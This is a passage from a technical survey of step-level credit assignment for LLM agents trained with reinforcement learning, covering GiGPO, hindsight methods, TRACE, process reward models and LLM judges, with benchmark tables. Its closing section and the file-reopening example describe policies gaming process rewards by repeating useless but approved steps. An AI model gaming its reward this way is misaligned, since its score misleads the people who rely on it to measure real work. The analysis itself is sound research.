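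A model can resume a math solution from the text so far because that text is the complete state. Resuming an agent's trajectory also requires restoring the state of the machine the agent was working on. Suppose a continuation of the bug repair starts from the text after the wrong edit, but in a fresh copy of the repository. The file no longer contains the edit, so the continuation may succeed as often as if the agent had never made it, in which case the edit receives no blame.

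The training system therefore has to restore files, running processes and databases along with the text. It can load a snapshot or rerun the earlier commands, but rerunning works only if the commands give the same results each time. Neither approach can restore a live website. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that few reinforcement-learning environments can resume from an intermediate state. Zhang cautions that even with text alone, feeding a prefix back may not reproduce the model's original internal state exactly. He recommends measuring how much the results vary between replicas of the same point, so that this variation is not mistaken for credit.

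### Comparing attempts at a shared state

GRPO already samples several attempts at each task. If two of them reach the same state and then act differently, each serves as a continuation for the other at no extra cost. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method, GiGPO, that uses these coincidences. In WebShop, a simulated online store, several attempts may arrive at the same page of search results. One opens the first item, another opens the second, and a third goes to the next page. GiGPO groups these actions and compares what followed. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works with the same kind of groups, gives the step credit in essentially this form:

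$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}=\frac{G_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}(G\text{ at this state})}{\mathrm{std}(G\text{ at this state})}.$$

$G_{i,t}$ is the final reward of attempt $i$, discounted for each step remaining after step $t$, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one. GiGPO adds this step credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

In the group of five repairs from the section on uniform credit, attempts A, B and C are in the same state after finding the right file. A and B then make the wrong edit and C makes the right one, but only B fails. Without discounting, the mean outcome from this state is 0.67, and the step credits are +0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B. The wrong edit's average credit is therefore −0.35. Adding GRPO's credits of +1.22 for A and −0.82 for B gives an average of −0.15, compared with +0.20 under GRPO alone. The improvement comes from the local baseline, as it does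 for a critic at $\lambda=1$. The wrong edit in attempt A still gets positive credit because A succeeded.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this by first averaging the returns of each action at a given state, so that the action gets the same credit there in every attempt. In the example, the wrong edit would have an average outcome of 0.5 in both A and B, below the state's average of 0.67. The method also pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action toward the state's average, since one success is weak evidence about the action that preceded it.

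#### States that rarely recur

If a state occurs only once, its step is compared only with itself, so the step credit is zero and the action gets only GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. Some versions instead compare the step with all the others in the task's group. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, between 30% and 36% of steps were at states that did not recur, and another 25% to 30% were in groups of two or three. In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, as it does in GRPO, so two successes that form a group and differ only by one step in length get +1 and −1.

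Coverage is also higher when measured by steps than by states. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) gives step credit only where attempts at the same task went from a shared state to different next states. Late in training, this condition held for 72% of steps in ALFWorld and 81% in WebShop, but for only 50% and 28% of distinct states. The steps that can receive credit are therefore concentrated in a few states that many attempts visit.

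Loosening the definition of "same state" gives more matches. The proximity-based method weights other states by their similarity. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) groups steps by a short list of yes-or-no facts representing what the agent believes about its situation. If matching uses only what came before the action, a poor match mostly adds noise by making the baseline less accurate. But ignoring important history can also result in comparing an agent that already holds the required object with one that has yet to find it.

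Software repairs and open web searches have far fewer exact matches. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO with GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO scored 27.7% against GRPO's 30.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 33.0% against 36.4% with a 30-billion-parameter one. These were apparently single runs, but GiGPO scored lower at both sizes.

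*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches searches by treating two as the same if they retrieved largely the same documents. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets extra credit, and more if other successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed ones do. Turns that only failed attempts cite get a larger penalty. The agent judges which turns mattered, so the credit does not depend on outcomes alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had 83 questions, so these gaps are about seven and five questions. On two other research benchmarks, the gains were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

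### Hindsight

Knowing that an attempt succeeded changes how probable it is that the agent took a particular action along the way. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned this into a credit rule. Let $h(a\mid s,\text{success})$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later succeeded. Its ratio to the policy's ordinary probability follows from Bayes' rule, as in the explanation of why uniform credit can teach, but now for a single state:

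$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

The advantage is then $V(s)\,(\rho-1)$. A ratio above 1 means the action made success more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. The true ratios for the successful repair are as follows.

| Segment | Chance of success before and after | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | True credit |
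|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | 0.4 → 0.7 | 1.75 | +0.56 | +0.3 |
| Makes a wrong edit | 0.7 → 0.2 | 0.29 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Reads the failed test | 0.2 → 0.6 | 3.00 | +1.10 | +0.4 |
| Writes the repair that passes | 0.6 → 1.0 | 1.67 | +0.51 | +0.4 |

The same steps count as helpful under the ratio and the true credit, but the ratio gives more weight to changes that start from a low chance of success. The hard part is estimating $h$, which the original method did with a separately trained model.

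#### Putting the outcome in the prompt

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduces HCAPO, which adds the successful outcome to the agent's prompt and calculates the probability the agent now assigns to each action it took. This takes one pass over the existing attempt, without generating new text, and accounts for about 8.3% of training time. HCAPO then multiplies the attempt's return by a ratio estimated from these probabilities, normalizes the result and adds it to GRPO's credit.

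That estimate departs from the definition because HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt, not by the same action's probability without the outcome. Suppose an attempt has two steps. The routine step has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the prompt contains the outcome, while the outcome raises the probability of the crucial step from 0.15 to 0.45. Under the definition, the ratios are 1 and 3. HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability, 0.70, and gets 1.36 and 0.64, so the routine step gets more credit than the crucial one. The paper calls the probability without the outcome intractable because natural language allows so many possible actions, but the probability of the text the agent wrote is available from sampling.

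HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, to avoid doing harm. The wrong edit in a successful repair therefore keeps at least the +1.22 it gets from GRPO. HCAPO can reward some steps of a successful attempt more than others, but its ratios can't distinguish good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt, because the return is zero and so is its product with any ratio.

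With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks. This was much better than the 77.6% for GRPO, which assigns uniform credit, but about the same as the 90.8% for GiGPO, which compares actions at shared states. Averaged over seven sets of search questions, HCAPO scored 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%.

#### Hindsight from a graph of attempts

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating $h$. If the environment is deterministic and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the ratio equals the value of the next state divided by the value of the current one. They estimate these values by merging identical states from all the attempts at a task into a graph, and then solving

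$$\hat\Phi(s)=\gamma\sum_a\hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s'_a),$$

where $\hat q(a\mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, $s'_a$ is the state that followed, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The value is 1 at a success and 0 at a failure. The credit for a step is the change in $\log\hat\Phi$, normalized among all the steps that leave the same state. Those steps share the same starting value, so normalization removes it, and the credit depends only on where each action led. The derivation begins with hindsight but ends with a value comparison at shared states, as in GiGPO.

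With the graph, a wrong edit can get negative step credit even in an attempt that succeeds, which was not possible with GiGPO. In the repair example, A and B make the same wrong edit and reach the same broken repository, from which only A succeeds. Ignoring the discount, the value there is 0.5 for both, while C's right edit leads to a value of 1. The normalized credits are −0.71 for the wrong edit in both A and B, and +1.41 for the right edit. The wrong edit's total credit in A is still positive, at +0.51, because Zhu and colleagues add GRPO's +1.22.

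This method bootstraps from a table of values instead of a critic, and it has a similar risk. If two states look identical but differ in some hidden way, the graph gives both the same value, and more attempts won't correct the error. A flaky test also breaks the assumption of a deterministic environment. A state that occurs only once gets no step credit.

GraphGPO, an earlier graph method from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), scores a step by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal along the shortest path found in any attempt. That path may depend on one lucky continuation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their average over next states with the best next state, success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. Calculating the graph credits took less than 0.1% of each training iteration.

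### Likelihood signals

If the correct answer to a task is known, training can measure progress toward it without waiting for a success. TRACE does this for search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the attempt so far and calculates the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the tokens in the correct answer. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.1$, and the credit for the next call is

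$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap gives a credit of about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. A rise in average log-probability from −5.1 to −5.0 gives a credit of only 0.02, while a rise from −0.2 to −0.1 gives 0.41. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so extra calls that reveal nothing can't increase the total. A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so Tao and colleagues give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the next two. They then add a fifth of this average to GRPO's advantage.

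On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6%, against 30.0% for GRPO, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6%, against 36.4%. Using the plain change in log-probability instead of the log-ratio gave 32.4% with the smaller model. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO. The differences between variants come from single runs, so the order of variants with similar scores is uncertain.

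TRACE uses the correct answer as well as the verdict, so it can give useful credit even when every attempt in a group fails. In such a group, GRPO's advantage is zero, and GiGPO and both hindsight methods have no successful attempt to work from. TRACE requires one extra pass of the frozen model over each attempt.

The signal measures how predictable the answer is, not how likely the agent is to give it. A page that mentions the right name among twenty others could raise the answer's probability without providing any evidence, and ruling out a wrong candidate might help the agent but barely raise that probability. The method also needs a short answer with little room for variation, and Tao and colleagues tested it only on tasks with such answers. A software bug may have many correct repairs, so scoring an agent by the probability of one reference patch would penalize it even if it was close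 to finding another.

#### Implicit rewards

Implicit process rewards don't require a known answer. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a second language model on outcomes during policy training and calculates a reward for each token from it:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ scales the reward. A token gets a positive reward if training on outcomes has made it more probable.

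Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this to agents by giving one reward to each turn and using the policy's previous version as the reference. They pair a successful attempt $\tau^+$ with a failed one $\tau^-$ and train the reward model to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(a_t^+)-\sum_t r(a_t^-)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. This pushes the total reward of the success above that of the failure. They normalize the individual turn rewards and add them to GRPO's credit.

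This loss uses only the totals, so errors in individual turn rewards can cancel, as in the fitted rewards that Jia and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues prove that at the optimum the turn rewards add up to the underlying quality of the attempt, apart from terms that don't affect which policy is best. They also describe the individual rewards as approximately unbiased, but their proof covers only the sum.

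The method requires training and storing a second model, but it needs no continuations. A group without both outcomes supplies no pairs, although a reward model trained on other tasks can still score its turns. Liu and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, on a visual box-pushing puzzle and on SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment where agents pursue social goals. They report gains over strong baselines on all three. In SOTOPIA, goal completion rose by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o.

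### Household tasks, a web store and search

Most of the 2026 results come from the same two benchmarks. The table below gives success rates for 7-billion-parameter models and the GRPO score each paper used for comparison. GACA (*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) keeps GiGPO's step credit but gives it more weight at turns where the agent's output was less predictable. GraphGPO's scores come from Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

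| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO on ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | 94.1% | 73.4% | 82.0% | 75.4% |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 73.4% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 77.6% | 83.6% | 66.1% |

The GRPO scores for the same model differ by up to 9 points between papers. On WebShop, HCAPO's 73.8% is below the GRPO score that Zhu and colleagues report. GACA and HCAPO took their GRPO scores from earlier publications, so differences in training setup may account for part of their improvement over GRPO.

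GACA's control experiments show how much of a reported gain can come from the training setup. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.9%, 24 points above a published GRPO score of 72.8%. But it was only 11 points above a run with the same training setup that used only credit for the whole attempt, which reached 85.9%. Step credit alone gave 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two gave 93.1%, so combining them helped. Each model size had only one training run, and the scores come from the checkpoint that did best in validation, so they are probably somewhat high.

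*AttnSR* (2026) spreads the outcome reward over earlier steps according to how much attention the agent's later steps paid to them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success rose from 91.2% with ordinary PPO to 97.1%. Giving later steps more of the reward produced only 92.3%, which suggests that the attention pattern mattered. On WebShop, success barely changed, from 40.2% to 41.0%, and the average score for partial completion fell slightly. The PPO baseline, which added no reward for individual steps, nearly matched HCAPO's 91.4% on ALFWorld, whereas the HCAPO paper lists PPO at 80.4%. The training and test setups differ, so this doesn't rank the two methods, but it is further evidence of how much a baseline can improve without any new form of credit.

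TRACE and Self-Credit used harder search tasks and models with up to 30 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. None of these results comes from software repair. The GACA experiments capped attempts at 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. In the HCAPO experiments, agents trained with GRPO averaged about 7.8 steps on WebShop, and those trained with HCAPO averaged about 5.8. The coding agents that Kumar examined took many more turns, and their edits can put a repository into far more states than a store has pages.

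## Process reward models and LLM judges that score each step

When every attempt at a task fails, most of the methods in the previous section cannot distinguish between the attempts. A process reward model (PRM) still can, because it scores the content of each step. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same scoring. In both cases, the score can measure several different things.

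### Four meanings of a step score

A correctness score measures whether the step contains a mistake. A value score estimates the chance of success after the step. A progress score estimates how much the step changed that chance. In a deterministic environment, this change equals the step's advantage. A rubric score measures how well the step follows a set of written rules.

The table applies all four to the bug repair, with an added step in which the agent reopens the file it has just found before editing it. The rubric's only rule is that the step must read or change the faulty file.

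| Segment | Correct? | Value afterward | Progress | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | Yes | 0.7 | +0.3 | Yes |
| Reopens the same file | Yes | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Makes a wrong edit | No | 0.2 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Reads the failed test | Yes | 0.6 | +0.4 | No |
| Writes the repair that passes | Yes | 1.0 | +0.4 | Yes |

Reading the failed test helps as much as writing the repair, yet it fails the rule and gets a lower value score than pointlessly reopening a file. The wrong edit meets the rule because it is in the right place. Reopening the file scores well on every measure except progress, so an agent rewarded with the sum of its correctness, value or rubric scores could raise its reward by reopening the file repeatedly.

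Of the four, only progress matches the true credit. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem that advantages, unlike action values, are safe to use as step rewards. Subtracting the previous step's value from the current step's value gives progress. Correctness can't be converted to progress this way, because a correct step may achieve nothing.

An advantage of correctness labels is that they don't depend on the agent, so they stay valid during training, while labels for value and progress go out of date. For example, a bad edit does little harm if the agent always notices and undoes it, so the edit's progress score should rise toward zero as the agent improves, even though the edit is still wrong.

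### Step labels from people and from continuations

The first step labels for language models came from people. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) reduced the rate of wrong final answers on grade-school math from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers with less labeling, so step feedback mostly improved the reasoning.

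Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 math solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a PRM on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so this result applies to selecting answers, not to training a policy.

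Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels each step automatically by sampling continuations from it. The label is either the share of continuations that reach the right answer (a soft label) or 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise (a hard label). Math-Shepherd trains a PRM on these labels once and then uses it to score new steps with little compute, whereas VinePPO has to keep sampling continuations. Training with PPO and this PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set of problems.

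Hard labels lose most of the information about value. After the wrong edit in the repair, the agent still succeeds 20% of the time, so at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. The edit would therefore usually get the same label as every good step around it.

Continuation labels also disagree with human ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated hard labels with seven models and found that the labels matched human judgments of correctness only 61% to 67% of the time. Some wrong steps got positive labels because the model later corrected itself, and some correct steps got negative labels because the model later made a mistake.

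Xie and colleagues treat both as noise because, they argue, a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues from it. That is right if the PRM is meant to find mistakes. If it is meant to assign credit, the label should reflect the agent's ability to recover, and the bigger problem is that a hard label measures that ability crudely.

To fix this, they use an LLM judge to discard the successes that came from explicitly correcting the step, which raises agreement with people to between 67% and 71%. They then use the PRM's predictions to revise labels that strongly conflict with them. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a math solution, these changes raised the average score of their 7-billion-parameter PRM from 30.4 to 57.4. Math-Shepherd's own PRM scored 31.5, and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with no special training, scored 61.9.

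### Progress under another policy

A weak agent's own continuations may not show whether a step helped. If the agent never repairs the bug, its value is zero both before and after it finds the right file, so finding the file is measured as zero progress.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures progress under a separate policy, called the prover. An action's score is its advantage under the prover rather than under the agent being trained.

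Suppose the prover is somewhat better than the agent and repairs the bug 20% of the time from the start and 60% of the time once it has the right file. Finding the file then earns +0.4. The same step would earn nothing with an expert prover that succeeds 99% of the time from either point, so the best prover isn't necessarily the strongest one. It has to succeed sometimes, but not so reliably that the agent's steps have no effect on its chances.

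Setlur and colleagues train a model to predict this progress and add its predictions to the outcome reward. They report that, on math problems, reinforcement learning was five to six times as sample-efficient as with an outcome reward model, and over 6% more accurate. For a coding agent, collecting the labels would also require restoring the machine to its state at each point being labeled.

### Scoring the steps of agents

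Correctness is harder to define for an agent than for a math solution. For example, opening the wrong file during a search is not necessarily an error. *AgentPRM* (Xi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an action by its promise (how likely it is to lead to the goal) and its progress. It derives the labels from outcomes using temporal-difference errors and generalized advantage estimation, without human labeling. The resulting model closely resembles a critic, but its reported benefit is in search, where choosing among candidate actions took less than an eighth of the compute that other methods needed.

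A rubric can score an agent's steps without learning from outcomes. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark before training starts. Five rules detect new evidence, such as a product page that shows a required feature, five detect completed operations, such as selecting the right option, and five detect invalid or repeated actions. Ordinary code then fills in the details of each task and checks the rules after every action, so training doesn't need a language model as a judge.

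Most of the reward goes to the first time an attempt satisfies each rule, so an agent can't collect that part repeatedly for the same discovery. The rest depends on every rule a step satisfies or breaks, including rules the attempt has already satisfied. The method adds these rewards to the outcome, compares the resulting returns at similar states, as GiGPO does, and then adds the credit for the whole attempt.

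Zhang and colleagues give a good reason for wanting such a signal. Early in training, 96.5% of their 1.5-billion-parameter agent's attempts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. They found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, but this figure overstates how often the rules can identify progress because it includes actions that were merely valid, which earn no positive reward in the method itself.

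A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rules succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 83.8% of WebShop's shopping tasks, averaged over three training seeds. GiGPO reached 90.8% and 72.8%, and GraphGPO 93.3% and 80.3%. The rule-based method also matches states more loosely than GiGPO, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. Both benchmarks report clearly whether an action worked and what it changed, so writing 15 rules to detect progress is much easier there than it would be for software repairs in general.

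#### Ranking finished repairs

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for software repair but scores only the finished trajectory. Although the abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, the method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so the reward is not dense.

For each bug, a trained model writes a rubric that can name the files likely to need changes, the kind of edit expected, and a reasonable number of steps. A second model gives the attempt a score $s$ between 0 and 1. It learned to do so from pairs of attempts in which one passed the tests and the other failed, or in which a language model preferred one under the rubric. The reward is

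$$R=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they pass,}\end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ between ½ and 1. Every passing attempt therefore gets more than every failing one, however badly the model misjudges them.

This safeguard works only when a group contains both passing and failing attempts. If all the attempts fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1-\gamma$, and the rubric scores determine the whole update, as strongly as test results would. A judge can contribute most in these groups because the test results give no signal, but that also means nothing corrects the judge's mistakes.

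On SWE-Bench Verified, the rubric reward raised the share of bugs repaired from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one, gains of about 12 to 14 tasks out of 500. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per bug, at least partly because the rubric can reward staying within a step budget. Han and colleagues started both kinds of training from the same checkpoints, so this is fairly direct evidence that judging whole attempts can help a coding agent. It doesn't show whether scoring the steps separately would help more.

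### What is lost in a single number

The rubric score in SWE-TRACE is a weighted sum, so an attempt that edits the right file after many wasted steps can get the same score as an efficient attempt that edits the wrong file. Scores are even harder to interpret when a judge directly returns one number, because 0.5 might mean that the step is probably wrong, that it is right but unhelpful, or that it meets half the rules.

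Coarse scores also lead to ties. With four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, a judge can give only five different rewards, and GRPO can't learn which of two attempts was better if both get the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, applied to whole answers to medical and scientific questions rather than to individual steps. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and policies trained on them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, a 20-billion-parameter model, those policies did better in seven of eight comparisons.

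However, when Zhang and colleagues checked the stronger judge against the majority view of three stronger models in four settings, its ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four. A judge's benchmark accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to how useful it is in training, because a slightly less accurate judge that tells more attempts apart may give the policy more to learn from.

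Small changes in how the judge works can also change the reward for the same answer. When the judge checked all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time, ties became more common in seven of eight settings, and repeated calls agreed less often in seven of eight. A 3-billion-parameter judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Scoring a 60-turn trajectory in one call would also save compute, but it could produce a similar bias between early and late turns.

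Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. An explanation written after the verdict cannot cause this error, but it may not give the actual reason for the verdict.

### Judges with a reference solution

An LLM judge can score steps using information that the final verdict doesn't contain, such as a complete reference solution. It can compare the agent's reasoning with that solution and give credit for reaching part of it. TRACE instead measured how predictable a known answer became over the trajectory.

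Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, tried this on math problems a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. The policy saw only the problem, while a copy of the original model, acting as judge, scored each attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human-written solution. One version scored the whole attempt, and the other scored each step, using the heading marks the model normally wrote between steps as boundaries. After 230 updates with these scores, all the policies trained for 500 more updates on final answers alone.

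| Reward in the first stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Judge, whole attempt | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| Judge, each step | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

Both judged versions did better on all four tests than training on final answers throughout, so partial credit helped on problems the model could almost never solve at first. Scoring each step was slightly ahead of scoring the whole attempt on three of the four tests before the second stage, but on only one afterwards. The competitions are small, with 30 problems in each AIME, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

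This is also an imperfect test of step scores, because the two versions turn scores into credit differently. If $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the step version uses

$$A_1=s_1-s_T,\qquad A_t=s_t-s_{t-1}\quad\text{for }t>1.$$

These credits always sum to zero. An attempt with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gets credits of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5, so training makes its first step less likely because the attempt later improved. An attempt with a perfect score at every step gets no credit. This oddity may not have mattered much, because two other formulas, including one that compares each score with the group's average, gave broadly similar results after the first stage.

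It is also unclear what the step scores measure. According to the method's description, the judge scores everything up to the current step, so the difference between consecutive scores would measure progress. But under the printed prompt, the judge scores whether a single step is a correct and useful move toward the reference. Subtracting consecutive scores of that kind would penalize a useful step if the step before it was more useful.

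#### Correct, missing and wrong references

Xiang and colleagues also tested how much the judge relied on the reference. They had it score the same attempts with the correct reference, with no reference, and with a reference from another problem. The table shows the average of two error rates: how often the judge gave a wrong solution a high score and how often it gave a right one a low score. Random guessing would give an average of 50%.

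| Task, with a 4-billion-parameter judge | Correct reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Science, multiple choice | 14.0% | 37.5% | 46.0% |
| Science, open answers | 11.4% | 25.2% | 36.7% |
| Code | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

In math, the reference mattered far more than the size of the judge. A judge with 14 billion parameters had error rates of 18.2% with the correct reference and 38.5% without one, both almost the same as the smaller judge's. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters was close to guessing in all three conditions.

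These rates are for complete solutions, where a judge given the reference can do well by comparing final answers, as a verifier already does. They don't measure how well the judge ranks failed attempts, where it is most needed. Xiang and colleagues compared the judge's scores for individual steps with the success rate of 32 continuations and found that the scores were noisier than the success rate but broadly followed it.

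The results for code are less encouraging for software agents. The judge was quite accurate without a reference, perhaps because it could trace what short programs do. But training on the whole-attempt scores raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to only 41.9% on a set of coding problems, while training on rewards from running the code raised it to 55.0%. Xiang and colleagues point out that correct programs can differ greatly from the reference and that unfinished code may not run. When tests are available, these scores are a poor replacement for them, though they might still be a useful addition.

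#### A judge that lowered the average

In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents, using a reward based mostly on comparing its final answers with known ones. This reward already worked, but in one run they added DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge, without reference evidence, to assess whether the model's reasoning was coherent and combined the retrieved information correctly. The judge gave one score for the entire reasoning, not one per step.

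After 50 updates, the average score over seven benchmarks was 57.58 without the judge and 56.29 with it, up from 53.42 before training. Six of the seven scores were lower with the judge. This is one comparison with a small difference, so it doesn't show that judges generally do harm.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Without evidence to check against, the judge had to rely on its own criteria for good reasoning. The varied training data may also have made the outcome reward so informative that the judge could add little. Both explanations fit the contrast with the ExpRL experiments, where the judge had a reference and the policy rarely succeeded. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation matters more.

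### Fluent mistakes

A process reward model (PRM) can fail to tell a wrong step from a correct one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that a leading PRM for math accepted 69% of the wrong steps in a benchmark while rejecting only 4% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to its training data. In the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps but only 14.2% of solutions are correct, because a solution can contain many correct steps before its first mistake.

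Not every PRM has this bias. Another PRM in the same comparison accepted only 26% of wrong steps but rejected 48% of correct ones. GPT-4o accepted 42% of wrong steps and rejected 17% of correct ones.

To reduce over-crediting, Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same beginning. Instead of labeling each step separately, the loss pushes the score of the correct step $a^+$ above that of the wrong one $a^-$:

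$$-\log\sigma\big(r(h,a^+)-r(h,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They create extra wrong steps by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early. Such a step is fluent and relevant, but the solution hasn't yet justified it. The resulting PRM, called PRISM, accepts 47% of wrong steps and rejects 13% of correct ones. That is still a lot of mistaken credit.

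They argue that accepting wrong steps does more damage than rejecting correct ones, and prove it for choosing the best of many answers. If a share $p$ of answers is right and a judge accepts every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the chance of choosing a right answer can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha},$$

however many answers there are to choose from. If the judge accepts no wrong answers, rejecting some right ones only means that it needs more candidates. Applying the step-level error rates to whole answers as a rough illustration, with $p=0.4$, the limit is 49% for the original PRM and 59% for PRISM. But real judges make both kinds of error, and then rejecting right answers lowers the limit too. With both included, the figures are 48% and 55%.

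In policy training, the argument is weaker. Suppose the policy maximizes the PRM's score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{r(h,a)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, overrating a wrong edit by 0.2 multiplies the policy's odds of choosing it over the right edit by about 7. Underrating the right edit by 0.2 has the same effect. Sampling more attempts does not correct either error.

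Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each PRM. The policy trained with PRISM scored higher on grade-school math (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly higher on MATH-500, but slightly lower on two other sets. They didn't include a policy trained on final answers alone, so their results can't show whether using either PRM is better than that simpler method.

### When the policy exploits the score

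Training reinforces whatever raises a policy's reward, including behavior that exploits the judge's mistakes. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues added learned rewards to a reward for correct math answers. The reward models had worked well for choosing among finished solutions, but in training some produced worse policies than the reward for correct answers alone. A policy could collect high step rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, much as an agent could by reopening the same file. The total could therefore be wrong even if the PRM judged every step correctly, so Gao and colleagues limited the total step reward for each solution.

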